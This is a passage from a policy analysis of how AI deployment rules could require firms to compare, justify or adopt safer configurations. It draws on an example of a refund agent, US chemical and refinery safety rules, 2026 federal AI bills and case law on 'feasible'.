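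The company should not choose the weights alone. Wrong refunds mostly cost the company money, while leaks hurt its customers, so it has a reason to set the weight for leaks too low. A regulator could publish a range of weights for each common harm and require companies to show whether their conclusion holds throughout the range. The measurements are uncertain too. Distinguishing a rate of four leaks per 10,000 from a rate of two would take nearly 120,000 trials per configuration, so the company would have to estimate leak rates partly from how each system works.

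Weights also allow many small benefits to outweigh a disaster. A veto prevents this by ruling out any option that exceeds a fixed limit on a severe harm, whatever its other merits. With a limit of £50,000 on losses in one night, only the drafting configuration would pass. But a limit treats losses of £49,000 and £51,000 as completely different, so it should apply only to a few harms that are very hard to undo. The limit should be on what a configuration could do if its safeguards failed, since trials can't measure rare events.

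A sensible order is to apply the vetoes, then look for dominance, and use weights only for what remains. If the vetoes rule out every configuration, the firm can still choose not to deploy.

### Presenting the comparison as a safety case

A reviewer needs to see how the test results support the conclusion. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power present such reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide it into claims, arguments and evidence. The phone company's might look like this:

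- **Claim:** for refunds up to £50, drafting causes no more wrong refunds than letting the model send them, and it can't lose more than £2,000 in a night.
- **Argument:** both configurations handled the same cases under the same attack effort, and the payment provider enforces the limit on losses.
- **Evidence:** the paired results, the testers' logs, the provider's written limits and a record of attempts to exceed them.

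Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that many safety cases relied on the claim that a system was "no worse than" another, without establishing whether the other system was safe or how much worse a system could be and still count as "no worse". At most 10% of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after deployment. An AI rule should require the firm to name the configuration it is comparing against, state the largest difference it would accept, and list the changes that would make the claim out of date.

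Setting out the reasoning this way helps a reviewer find the weakest step and decide which tests to rerun. It can also make a poor argument look rigorous, because the firm chooses the evidence. The firm should therefore have to list every comparative test it ran, including any it stopped early, and explain each result that counts against its claim.

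## Analysing alternatives or having to adopt them

Suppose the phone company's tests show that refunds are safest when the agent drafts them and a clerk sends them. Whether the company must then work that way depends on whether the law requires it only to analyse alternatives or to adopt the safer one unless that is infeasible. Some laws fall between these two duties, requiring a company to justify its choice. Others let the regulator decide after reading the company's analysis.

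| Duty | What counts as a breach | How an inspector proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse only | The analysis is missing, late or incomplete | Checks the file against the list in the rule |
| Analyse and explain the choice | The firm gives no reason for rejecting a safer option, or a false one | Compares the reasons with the firm's test logs, budgets and emails |
| Adopt unless infeasible | The firm runs the riskier configuration without a valid infeasibility claim | Checks what the agent can do, then tests the claim |
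| Regulator chooses | The firm submits no analysis or disobeys the resulting order | Compares the running system with the order |

It is easy to prove that a file is missing or that a company disobeyed an order. But if the law only requires companies to analyse alternatives, a poor analysis is usually lawful as long as it is complete. A regulator that issues orders has to do the difficult work before issuing one.

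It is harder to prove that a reason is false. Suppose the company wrote that drafting would take six clerks. An inspector who finds records of a trial in which two clerks kept up has a strong case. If the company never ran a trial, the inspector can only dispute its estimate, so the rule should also make an unsupported reason a breach.

Under a duty to adopt safer alternatives unless they are infeasible, the payment provider's records will quickly show whether the agent can send refunds. Experts will have to judge whether the company could have managed without that permission, and the answer may depend on who has the burden of proof.

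### The federal chemical rule

The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency combined these duties in a rule it signed in February 2024. The *Risk Management Program Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Final Rule* requires certain plants in industries with high accident rates to conduct a "safer technologies and alternatives analysis", and requires some of them to install safeguards.

The analysis applies to oil refineries and chemical manufacturers with processes in Program 3, the agency's strictest tier of accident-prevention rules. In its regular hazard review, a plant must consider inherently safer designs first, then passive, active and procedural measures.

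Some of these plants must also assess whether the inherently safer designs they considered are practicable. They include plants that have recently had a reportable accident, plants within a mile of another covered refinery or chemical plant, and refineries that use hydrofluoric acid to make a petrol ingredient. These plants must also put in place at least one passive measure, such as a containment wall, or something that reduces the risk as much. If no passive measure is practicable, they may use an active or procedural one.

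A plant could therefore find a practicable way to eliminate a hazard and lawfully build a wall instead. Under a similar AI rule, the phone company could let its agent keep sending refunds as long as they came from a separate account with a small balance. That would limit the company's losses, but the agent could still pay the wrong people.

No plant has yet had to complete the federal analysis. In January 2017, EPA first issued a rule requiring such an analysis. EPA records that most of that rule never took effect, and the agency rescinded or changed parts of it in 2019. The 2024 version gave plants until May 2027.

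On 24 February 2026, under a new administration, the EPA proposed to stop requiring the alternatives analysis at existing plants but keep it for new ones, according to Harvard EELP's *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). BSI, a standards and consulting company, adds that existing plants would also no longer have to put measures in place. The EPA estimates that the proposal would save industry about $235 million to $242 million a year. The alternatives analysis accounts for only part of those savings, because the proposal includes 14 areas of change, according to the law firm Sidley's newsletter, *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026).

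The agency says it wants to remove burdens where no specific data show that the rules reduce accidents. Such data could hardly exist for the alternatives analysis, because its deadline had not arrived. Opponents don't have the data either. According to a statement in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Administration Weakens Safeguards, Putting Millions of People at Risk* (2026), serious chemical accidents continue across the country. This shows that the hazard is real, but not that an alternatives analysis would have prevented the accidents.

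The agency does not appear to have issued a final rule. Public comments closed on 11 May 2026, and SEJ's headline of 2 July, *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), still described the changes as a proposal. Until the agency finalises them, the 2024 duty remains law. States and industry groups are challenging that duty in *Oklahoma v. EPA*, a case that Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* dates to May 2024. Sidley expects lawsuits over the next version too.

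The most useful lesson for someone drafting an AI requirement is about timing. A three-year deadline gave plants time to prepare, but it also gave a new government time to withdraw the duty before anyone had to comply. A six-month deadline could be reasonable for a deployer that only has to compare permissions.

For chemicals, it makes sense to apply more lenient rules to existing plants, because rebuilding a plant costs far more than changing a design. The case for leniency is much weaker for AI permissions, which are as easy to withdraw from an old agent as from a new one. Exempting existing agents would also give firms a reason to keep adding permissions to them.

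### New Jersey and California

Since 2008, New Jersey has required every plant covered by its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act to review inherently safer technology. The plant sends the state a report that lists the measures it will adopt, with a schedule, and explains why it considers any others infeasible. The state can object to a weak justification, but the rule does not require plants to adopt the measures they identify.

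California's Safer Consumer Products programme leaves the decision to the state's Department of Toxic Substances Control. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Material Concerns*, a law firm's newsletter, describes how it works:

1. The department lists a consumer product that contains a worrying chemical. In January 2026, for example, it began the process of listing shampoos and hand-washing detergents that contain more than a trace of 1,4-dioxane.
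2. Companies that make the product for sale in California analyse whether they could remove, reduce or replace the chemical, or redesign the product.
3. The department chooses a response. It can do nothing, require labels or other information, restrict the product's use, or ban its sale.

One listing covers every manufacturer, so the department can compare their analyses. If nine companies call a substitute unworkable and the tenth already sells it, the department has reason to doubt the nine. But companies know that the department may use their analyses to justify a ban, which gives them a reason to make the alternatives look bad.

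The process is slow because the department must justify each listing and then wait for the analyses. In 2022 California's legislature allowed the department to rely on published studies of alternatives instead of waiting for manufacturers to submit their own.

An AI regulator could use the Californian method for common products. It might list "customer-service agents that send refunds without approval", collect analyses from 40 companies, and set one limit for all of the companies. It couldn't do this for every unusual agent a firm builds for itself.

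### Whether analysis alone is enough

A duty only to analyse alternatives is cheap, and firms have little to challenge in court because they still decide whether to adopt one. It can still change what firms do, because managers may discover that the safer option costs almost nothing, or may not want a record showing that they knew about it and did nothing.

Some evidence for this comes from American states that require factories to plan how to use or release fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plans. In 2007, the economist Lori Bennear compared factories in these states with factories elsewhere. Those that had to plan cut their toxic releases more, but the extra reductions faded after about six years. One plausible reason is that the first plans used up the cheap improvements.

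Firms can also satisfy the duty without seriously considering alternatives. A consultant could sell the same analysis to a hundred deployers, changing only the names. Even an honest analysis mostly leads a firm to prevent harm that the firm itself would have to pay for. The phone company will probably act on a finding that drafting prevents wrong refunds, but it has less reason to act on a finding that another configuration would leak the bank details of fewer customers.

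A duty to adopt safer alternatives is most valuable where people outside the firm bear the harm. California's refinery rule is the leading example. The drawback is that officials must judge engineering decisions they did not make and may not fully understand. If they reject a firm's claim that an alternative is infeasible and the alternative then fails, the firm will blame them.

Firms also have more reason to sue when a rule forces them to change a product. In 1989, after about ten years of work, the Environmental Protection Agency banned most products containing asbestos under the Toxic Substances Control Act. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, largely because the agency had not shown that a less burdensome rule would be inadequate. The agency did not ban another existing chemical under that law until after Congress rewrote it in 2016. If a lawsuit over an AI model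 took even two years, the model would probably be out of use before the case ended.

The objection to officials making design decisions is weaker for permissions, because a regulator can require the payment provider to reject a model's refunds without understanding how the model works. This suggests using the adopt-unless-infeasible duty for a short list of permissions whose misuse hurts outsiders and is hard to undo, such as deleting medical records. For other deployments that need an analysis, a duty to analyse and explain is probably enough. It takes little more work than analysis alone and gives an inspector something to check.

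### Making compliance worth more than evasion

A firm that thinks only about money will obey a rule if the expected penalty is greater than what it gains by breaking it. If *G* is the gain, *q* the chance that the regulator catches the firm and *F* the fine, the condition is

*q* × *F* > *G*, or *F* > *G* / *q*

Letting the agent send refunds unreviewed would save the phone company 333 hours of clerks' time a month, or about £72,000 a year at £18 an hour. To outweigh that saving, the annual fine must exceed £720,000 if inspectors catch one offender in ten each year, or £144,000 if they catch half. A regulator can therefore rely on smaller fines if it makes offences easier to detect, for example by having payment providers report which customers let software send money without approval.

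American environmental officials usually calculate a penalty by starting with the money the violator saved and adding an amount for the seriousness of the offence. Taking back only the savings would not deter anyone, because a firm that was caught would break even and a firm that escaped would keep its gain.

Fines work poorly on a firm that can't pay them or that expects to earn more than the maximum fine. An order to stop works in both cases, because it ends the gain. The regulator can limit the order to the dangerous permission, as it would when an analysis lapses.

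A fine also falls on a company's shareholders, while the manager who ignored the rule may have left. A rule can give senior staff a personal stake by making an officer certify the analysis. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 does this for American companies' financial reports, and an executive who wilfully certifies a false one can face up to 20 years in prison. An AI certificate should cover facts the officer can check, such as whether the firm disclosed every comparative test it ran. If officers had to certify that a system was "safe", they would either refuse or sign something so qualified that it meant nothing.

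### The 2026 federal AI proposals

Three serious bills on frontier AI are before Congress, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which leaked in October.

| Proposal | Who evaluates models | How the government could stop one |
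|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Emergency order from the Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | By refusing the approval needed for release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government staff inside AI companies | By blocking its release, or with an emergency order |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators that certify themselves | By persuading a federal court |

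This paragraph describes the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July, and the bill has since changed. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. One violation lasting a year could therefore bring a $365 million penalty, which might not deter a developer that expected to earn $1 billion from a model. The emergency power matters more, and it extends to models that developers use internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

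The SAFE AI Act would also introduce civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timetable, since most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

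Anthropic's draft would give the government the least power. Hashim's critical commentary, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), reports that the court would decide "without deference" to the Commerce Department, and that the department could not set safety standards. After the draft leaked, Anthropic said it would revise the part that overrides state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

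None of the four appears to require a comparison with safer alternatives. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats a developer's precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a model with $10 billion in expected benefits and $4 billion in expected harm would pass. A less autonomous version might bring $9.8 billion in benefits and $1 billion in harm, which is $2.8 billion better overall, but the developer would have no duty to look for it.

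The SAFE AI Act comes closest, because it would let a federal AI centre require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Officials could then impose one feature of a safer configuration without first comparing it with others.

Safer alternatives would matter even under Anthropic's draft, because the court would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. That harm is smaller if a safer configuration can do most of the same work, so the Commerce Department would have good reason to bring an alternatives analysis to court.

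A drafter could add a safer-alternatives duty to these bills with few other changes. The July FRONTIER Act already requires large developers to publish how they decide whether to release a model or use it internally. An added line could require them to name the safer alternatives they considered and explain why they rejected them. The MONITOR Act could support a duty to adopt them, because the regulator could withhold approval until the developer either chose the safer version or showed that it was infeasible. But all four proposals target frontier model developers, so the phone company could still let its agent send refunds without considering any alternative.

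## California's refinery rule, clause by clause

Section 5189.1 of California's workplace safety regulations is the fullest working example of a duty to adopt safer alternatives unless they are infeasible. It has applied to the state's oil refineries since 1 October 2017. The section's structure could largely be reused in an AI rule, but its wording has gaps, and the refining industry has fought parts of the section since 2019.

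A fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond on 6 August 2012 led to the rule. A corroded pipe ruptured, and the escaping vapour engulfed 19 employees, who narrowly avoided serious injury. About 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment in the following weeks, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Board Action Report* (2026).

The pipe had thinned because sulphur compounds in hot oil corrode steel. Steel with more chromium resists this, so a safer alternative existed. According to a legislative analysis in CalMatters' *SB 966* (2026), managers largely ignored the concerns workers had raised about the corrosion. Some of Chevron's own staff had written industry papers on the subject.

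A governor's working group recommended stronger rules, and California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board adopted section 5189.1 in May 2017. The state's director of industrial relations called the rule the most protective in the nation for refinery workers and their neighbours (Insurance Journal, 2017).

### How the analysis works

The rule's version of an alternatives analysis is a "hierarchy of hazard controls analysis". In the text published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, refineries had five years to analyse all their existing processes, and they must renew each analysis at least every five years. They must also do one when:

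- a routine hazard review finds that a major accident is possible and recommends a change
- the investigation of a major incident leads to recommendations
- the refinery proposes a "major change"
- engineers are designing a new process, unit or plant.

Replacing worn equipment with a part that meets the same specification does not count as a change, so a refinery could swap a corroded pipe for a new one of the same steel without an analysis. The five-year renewal matters here because it makes the refinery consider whether a better steel exists.

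The review team must have expertise in engineering and operations and include someone who knows the method. It also needs at least one operating employee who currently works on the process. That person may know, for example, that a valve shown as automatic on the drawings has been on manual control for a year. The team works in this order:

1. It gathers data on the process and ranks the risks.
2. For each hazard, it lists and analyses all the possible safety measures, from the most to the least preferred.
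3. It searches public information for other measures, such as those "achieved in practice" in refining and related industries.
4. It writes recommendations in order of preference.
5. It completes a report within 90 days of making the recommendations, which the refinery keeps for the life of the process.

The rule's order of preference has five levels, one more than Contra Costa Health's, because it splits inherent safety into first-order and second-order measures. A first-order measure eliminates a hazard, such as by replacing a toxic chemical with a harmless one. A second-order measure makes a release less severe or less likely without adding a safety device. Chromium steel would probably be second-order, because the pipe would still carry hot oil but would be less likely to burst. The other three levels are passive, active and procedural safeguards, in that order.

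The team must first recommend inherent measures "to the greatest extent feasible", and then safeguards that "effectively" reduce the remaining risk. A refinery that installs a better pipe may still need gas detectors and an emergency plan.

### What the refinery must do with a recommendation

Subsection (x) makes the team's recommendations binding. The refinery must carry out each one unless it demonstrates in writing that:

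- the analysis behind it contains material factual errors,
- it is not relevant to process safety, or
- it is infeasible, a finding that the refinery may not base "solely on cost".

The rule defines "feasible" as capable of being done successfully within a reasonable time, taking into account health, safety, economic, environmental, legal, social and technological factors. Cost can therefore be one reason for rejecting a safer alternative, but not the only one. For example, a refinery might reject chromium steel because it was expensive and no supplier could deliver it for four years.

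The refinery may also substitute another measure if it shows that the order of inherent safety is equal or higher. It could perhaps line the pipe with a resistant alloy, but it couldn't keep the old pipe and inspect it more often. If the team recommended a safeguard, the refinery may choose another that protects at least as well.

Before rejecting or changing a recommendation, the refinery must let the team comment, and it must keep any written comments with its final decision. The team can't overrule the refinery, and the state doesn't approve rejections in advance. But a manager who wants to call a measure infeasible knows that an operator can put a disagreement on file and that the state can demand the file under subsection (w).

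For each recommendation it accepts, the refinery names a person responsible and sets a completion date within these limits:

| Type of work | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Work that doesn't require shutting down the process | 30 months after the analysis |
| Work that follows an incident investigation or compliance audit | 18 months after the investigation or audit |
| Work that requires a shutdown | The next scheduled maintenance shutdown |

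The refinery must still correct process safety hazards promptly, using interim safeguards if the permanent fix will take longer. If it can't meet a deadline, it must record why, set a new date and make both available to the affected workers.

The restriction on cost has two gaps, because it appears only in the clause on rejecting recommendations. The review team must also judge what is feasible, and nothing in the text stops it from leaving a measure out of its recommendations because of cost alone. Its report must describe every measure it analysed but give reasons only for those it recommends, so it needn't explain the omission. The deadlines' exception for infeasibility doesn't mention cost either, so a refinery could accept a recommendation and then argue every year that it can't yet afford the work. A drafter can close both gaps by putting the restriction in the definition of "feasible",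 so that it applies wherever the word appears.

### The lawsuits and the settlement

On 9 July 2019, the Western States Petroleum Association, the refiners' lobby, filed two lawsuits against the rule. In state court, it argued that parts of the rule were unnecessary, unclear and in conflict with California statutes. In federal court, it argued that the provisions on worker representatives conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on collective bargaining.

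Neither court decided whether the rule was valid. The two sides settled in September 2024, and the association dropped both cases that month. The *Settlement Agreement* required Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, to propose amendments in wording agreed with the association. Cal/OSHA could not promise that the amendments would pass, because the standards board votes independently. If the board did not adopt them within three years, the association could sue again. The agreement also paused the time limits for new lawsuits until about September 2028.

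Unions and community groups had no part in the negotiations, according to Inside Climate News' *‘Secret Deal’ in California Would Weaken Regulations for Oil Refineries*.

### The proposed amendments

The state published the agreed amendments in November 2025. They left subsection (x) unchanged but would have altered much of what comes before it.

| Subject | Rule in force | Proposed amendment |
|---|---|---|
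| Major change | Includes any alteration that adds or worsens a hazard | An alteration counts only if it takes operations outside established safe limits |
| Public information | The search must include measures "achieved in practice" | A note says the search "may" include them |
| Ranking | The team makes recommendations in order of the five levels | The same, but the team selects what it judges most effective against all the hazards affected |
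| Measures not recommended | No reasons required | The report must give reasons |
| Worker representative | May come from outside the refinery, for example from the international union | Must be an employee on site |
| Hazardous materials | No minimum quantity | Small quantities exempt |

The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Initial Statement of Reasons* presents the amendments as clarifications. It estimates that the state's 11 refineries would spend a total of $21,260.80 to update procedures and training materials. The BlueGreen Alliance (2025), a coalition of unions and environmental groups, argued that the amendments would weaken the rule in four significant ways.

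The critics have the better case on "achieved in practice", because a team that is allowed to ignore what other refineries have done can more easily call a measure impractical. The department maintains that the team would still have to search just as widely as before. The industry's complaint that the wording is vague has some merit, since the rule doesn't say which industries are "related", but a list would have fixed that.

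The narrower definition of "major change" also reduces what the rule covers. Suppose an AI rule required a new analysis only when a refund agent exceeded its approved limit of £50. The phone company could then give the agent access to customers' bank details without an analysis, as long as refunds stayed within that limit. The industry replied that the existing definition covers trivial changes, which is a fair objection to the part that covers any new equipment.

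The change to the ranking is harder to judge. Removing one hazard can increase another, so a team needs some freedom to depart from the order. But the amendment kept the order and also directed the team to choose whatever it judged most effective, without specifying which instruction takes priority. A team could have used this conflict to justify choosing an alarm over a safer pipe. A better amendment would allow a departure only if the team identified the hazard that the higher-ranked measure would make worse.

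The requirement that the team explain why it doesn't recommend a measure would have closed part of the first gap in the cost restriction. An AI rule should include this requirement.

### The 2026 vote and what followed

The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Agenda* (2026) listed the amendments for adoption on 17 September 2026. The board rejected them unanimously, according to *Steelworkers, Bluegreen Alliance beat oil giant ‘safety’ plans* (Gruenberg, 2026), an article on the pro-labour news site People's World that dates the vote to 18 September. The 2017 text therefore remains in force.

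The agreed text of the amendments would still have let a union select a refinery employee to take part in safety reviews, but the union could no longer have sent an outside official. Refineries would also have met the participation duty by giving notice of each review and considering what workers told them. These changes were milder than the ones Gruenberg describes, which would have barred union representatives and other workers from the reviews.

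The California Environmental Protection Agency (CalEPA) has a parallel set of refinery rules and reached the opposite result. It finalised its amendments in 2026, including changes to how refineries review hazards, according to LAist's *After refinery explosions, California lawmakers move to preserve safety rules*. CalEPA's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) lists comments from the refiners' lobby, the United Steelworkers, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board and two members of Congress. A refinery may now have to follow two different rules for much the same analysis.

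The union also tried to protect part of the rule by putting it in a statute, which the board could not amend. Senate Bill 966 covered workers' participation, their right to stop dangerous work and the reporting of hazards, but not the ranking of measures or the restriction on cost. It passed the state Senate by 30 votes to 9 in May 2026 and cleared an Assembly committee in August. The California Department of Finance opposed the bill in its *Department of Finance Bill Analysis* (2026), partly because it might provoke more litigation. On 31 August, the last day for passing bills that session, an Assembly member had it moved to the inactive file, so its supporters would have to start again with a new bill.

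The petroleum association is now free to renew its lawsuits. The board's September agenda still listed both 2019 cases as pending litigation, two years after their dismissal, but it is unclear whether the association has filed anything new. If it sues again, a court may finally have to decide whether terms such as "achieved in practice" are clear enough to enforce. An AI rule that uses such terms should define them.

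### Whether the rule has made refineries safer

The California Department of Industrial Relations says refineries have complied with the rule, "with significant improvements in safety performance", but that the industry still has significant upsets. It gives no figures for the improvement. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board closed one of its 2014 recommendations to California in March 2026 and recorded the state's response as acceptable, but this is little evidence about accident rates.

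Serious refinery fires have continued under the rule. PBF Energy's Martinez refinery caught fire in February 2025, and in October an explosion at Chevron's El Segundo refinery rattled windows in nearby neighbourhoods. In *California shouldn't let oil companies rewrite refinery safety rules*, Choi and Plurkowski (2026) cite a string of recent fires and chemical releases as a reason to keep the rule. The fires show that the rule doesn't prevent every accident, but they don't show how many accidents would have happened without it.

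No controlled evaluation has tested whether the rule reduces major fires, and one would be difficult with only 11 refineries. If each refinery would average one major fire every ten years without the rule, the state would expect about nine fires in eight years. If the rule halved the risk, it would expect four or five. But even if the rule did nothing, there would be about a 6% chance of four fires or fewer. Eight years of data could easily fail to show an effect even if the rule prevented half of all major fires.

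Enforcement citations don't help much either. Gross (2026), in *California Refinery That Locked Out Workers Fined for Safety Violations*, reported that the state fined Marathon's plant in Martinez in November 2026 for failing to train replacement workers properly. That case concerned training, not a refusal to adopt a safer measure, and section 5189.1 may not apply to the plant because it makes renewable fuels.

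The economic case for the rule rests on forecasts. In 2016 the research organisation RAND estimated that the state's planned refinery regulations would cost the industry about $58 million a year. It also estimated that a 2015 explosion at the Torrance refinery had cost California drivers about $2.4 billion in higher petrol prices. On those figures, the regulations would pay for themselves if they prevented one such accident about every 40 years. This probably overstates the rule's benefits, because some of the money drivers paid went to other refiners as extra profit.

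Refineries' files could provide better evidence. Refineries must document every recommendation they reject or change, so the state could count how many inherent safety measures the teams proposed and how many the refineries adopted, and review why they refused the rest. An AI regulator could collect this information in a standard form from the start.

### Translating the rule for AI

An AI rule should not copy Section 5189.1's clause on who must comply, which covers only sites with the industry code for petroleum refining. Marathon's Martinez plant refined oil for more than a century before converting to renewable fuels, and it had an accident while starting up a unit in November 2023, according to the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Petition 601 Adopted Decision*. In August 2025 the state was still seeking comments on a draft that would extend the rule to such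 plants, according to Cal/OSHA's *Inclusion of Renewable Refineries in Section 5189.1* (2025). A trigger based on an AI system's permissions would avoid this problem.

The deadlines don't suit AI either. A refinery may need 30 months to order equipment and schedule contractors, but in that time the phone company would probably have replaced its model several times.

A search for measures "achieved in practice" would at first find fewer for AI deployment than for refineries, which can draw on decades of published engineering standards and accident reports. Few companies publish how they configure their agents, so the regulator's list of proven alternatives would have to supply the rest.

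The review team is easy to copy in a large company but not in a small one. A shop with five employees might have only its owner and a bookkeeper to review an invoice agent, and neither may know how to test it. For common products, the vendor could supply a standard analysis, and the shop would confirm only its own permissions and payment limits. But the vendor would then be judging alternatives to its own product, so the regulator should check that analysis.

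In this table, "partly" means that the principle carries over but the refinery wording would not work for AI.

| Refinery clause | AI equivalent | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|
| Covers one industry | Covers listed permissions and areas of use | No |
| New process, major change or major incident requires an analysis | New permission, riskier model or incident requires one | Yes |
| Team includes an operating employee | Team includes someone who does the work, such as a refunds clerk | Yes, except in very small firms |
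| Five ranked levels | The same order, with a test of how hard it would be to restore a withdrawn permission | Partly |
| Search for measures "achieved in practice" | Search of the regulator's list, suppliers' products and published methods | Partly |
| Report within 90 days of the recommendations | Report before the new permission takes effect | Partly |
| Renewal every five years | Renewal every 12 months | Partly |
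| Rejection only for factual error, irrelevance or infeasibility | The same three grounds | Yes |
| Infeasibility not "solely on cost" | The same, written into the definition of "feasible" | Yes |
| Substitute of an equal or higher order | The same, with a paired test to show that the substitute is as safe; a filter can't replace a withdrawn permission | Partly |
| Team comments on rejected recommendations | The same, with the comments kept in the analysis | Yes |
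| 18 or 30 months to finish the work | Before launch for a new deployment, six months for an existing one | No |
| Wait for the next maintenance shutdown | None, because software rarely needs one | No |
| Interim safeguards | A clerk approves each refund until the permanent fix is ready | Yes |
| State can demand all documents | The same, plus a duty on the developer to supply records the deployer doesn't hold | Partly |

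## Defining "infeasible"

Under an adopt-unless-infeasible duty, the meaning of "infeasible" determines how often a firm must change its plans. If it means "impossible", the phone company must have clerks send refunds however much it costs. If it means "not worth the money", the company will usually find a reason to refuse. American, British and European law fall at different points between these two meanings.

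### American workplace law

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, to set toxic-substance limits that protect workers "to the extent feasible". The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears employers' appeals, used to read "feasible" as requiring it to weigh costs against benefits. In *Sun Ship Inc* (1982), it acknowledged that the Supreme Court had since rejected that approach.

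In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld OSHA's new limits on cotton dust, which causes a lung disease that had disabled at least 35,000 current and former mill workers. OSHA estimated that the limits would cost the industry $656.5 million, and manufacturers argued that the agency had to show a reasonable relationship between that cost and the benefits. The Court disagreed, holding that "feasible" means "capable of being done". It reasoned that Congress had already placed workers' health above all other considerations except those that would make protecting it unachievable.

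The justices also noted that Congress uses explicit language when it wants costs and benefits compared. For example, its offshore drilling law excuses operators from using the safest technology if the extra benefits are "clearly insufficient" to justify the extra costs. Drafters of a US AI rule should be just as explicit, because a court may read "feasible" alone as ruling out the comparison.

The lower courts had to work out what "capable of being done" requires in practice. The main case is *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), about lead in factory air, in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., split feasibility into two parts:

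- **Technological:** a typical firm must have a reasonable chance of meeting the limit in most of its operations. OSHA can require levels that no plant has ever reached, as long as it gives the industry time to develop the technology. Lead smelters got ten years.
- **Economic:** the cost must not threaten the existence or competitive structure of the industry. It may ruin some "marginal firms".

OSHA still has to produce evidence for each industry, and the court sent the lead rule back for more work on several of them. When six industries challenged the new findings, the D.C. Circuit (1991) upheld every finding except that makers of brass and bronze ingots could afford to comply.

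The same court applied both tests to silica, a dust that scars the lungs, after OSHA halved the permitted level. The D.C. Circuit (2017) accepted that the limit was technologically feasible in general industry because employers could meet it in 87 of 90 job categories. Most fracking companies could not yet meet it, but OSHA had given them five years to comply. The agency relied partly on an inventor who had developed one control in three years, and the judges thought that was enough.

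OSHA generally treats a rule as affordable if it costs less than 1% of an industry's revenue or 10% of its profit. Above those levels, it investigates further. For fracking, the cost was 0.56% of revenue and 7.94% of profit. Small fracking firms exceeded the thresholds, but the court held that this did not make the rule infeasible.

A single firm's finances can still matter when OSHA enforces a rule. An appeals court set aside an order for the foundry Smith Steel to install controls because there was too little evidence that they were economically feasible. According to OSHRC, the judge who reconsidered the case looked at whether the company could afford the controls.

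The American approach makes it hard for a firm that lags behind its industry to use that as an excuse. Its weakness is that it compares cost with what the industry can afford, not with the harm avoided. It could therefore require a rich industry to spend heavily on a small improvement, and excuse a poor one from a cheap measure that would save many lives.

### American air permits

A company that wants to build a large new source of air pollution in an area with clean air must use the "best available control technology". Michigan DEQ, a state environmental agency, defines this as an emission limit based on the maximum reduction that is "achievable", taking into account energy, environmental and economic impacts and other costs. The agency lists five steps for finding it:

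1. Identify all the control technologies.
2. Eliminate those that are technically infeasible.
3. Rank the rest by how much pollution they prevent.
4. Evaluate the most effective one, including its costs and side effects.
5. Select the most effective one that survives.

The evaluation begins with the most effective option, so the applicant has to give a reason for each step down the list. The search in step 1 is wide, and Michigan DEQ tells applicants to include processes that inherently pollute less and technology they could transfer from elsewhere.

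Applicants must also check a public database of past decisions. According to EPA's *RACT/BACT/LAER Clearinghouse (RBLC) Basic Information*, the database is meant to help permitting agencies share information and decide future cases. EPA says the exported files may include links to draft permits, fact sheets, responses to public comments and final permits. An official can therefore see whether another state has already required a filter that an applicant calls unworkable.

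What counts as available changes over time. In 1992 the head of the EPA sent back a permit for a waste incinerator at the Brooklyn Navy Yard. According to an EPA memo, sorting waste before burning it had become an available way to reduce nitrogen oxides after the agency ruled on an earlier permit in Spokane.

Comparison with earlier permits can also help an applicant, because if regulators judge every plant against the others, none has to be the first to meet a stricter limit. In the dispute that led to the EPA Environmental Appeals Board's *Inter-Power of New York, Inc* (1994), the EPA's regional office declined to make a power plant burn coal with less sulphur, partly because the proposed emission limit was already the lowest for any such plant in the Northeast, except for one with a unique coal source.

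The office's other reason was incremental cost, the extra money spent for each extra unit of pollution removed. Firms could use this measure to make inherent safety look expensive. Suppose drafting costs the phone company £72,000 a year in clerks' time and prevents 720 wrong refunds, or £100 each. If the company first buys a £10,000 monitor that catches 540 of them, drafting would prevent only 180 more than the monitor for an extra £62,000, or £344 each.

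The higher figure fairly measures what drafting adds if the monitor works as well as the company expects. An AI rule should therefore require both figures.

The air-permit rules set no general threshold for excessive cost. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s BACT Guidance for Greenhouse Gases from Stationary Sources* notes that the federal guidance on greenhouse gases gave states no cost thresholds and left these to vary case by case. This lets officials respond to local conditions, but a firm can't predict what cost they will consider too high.

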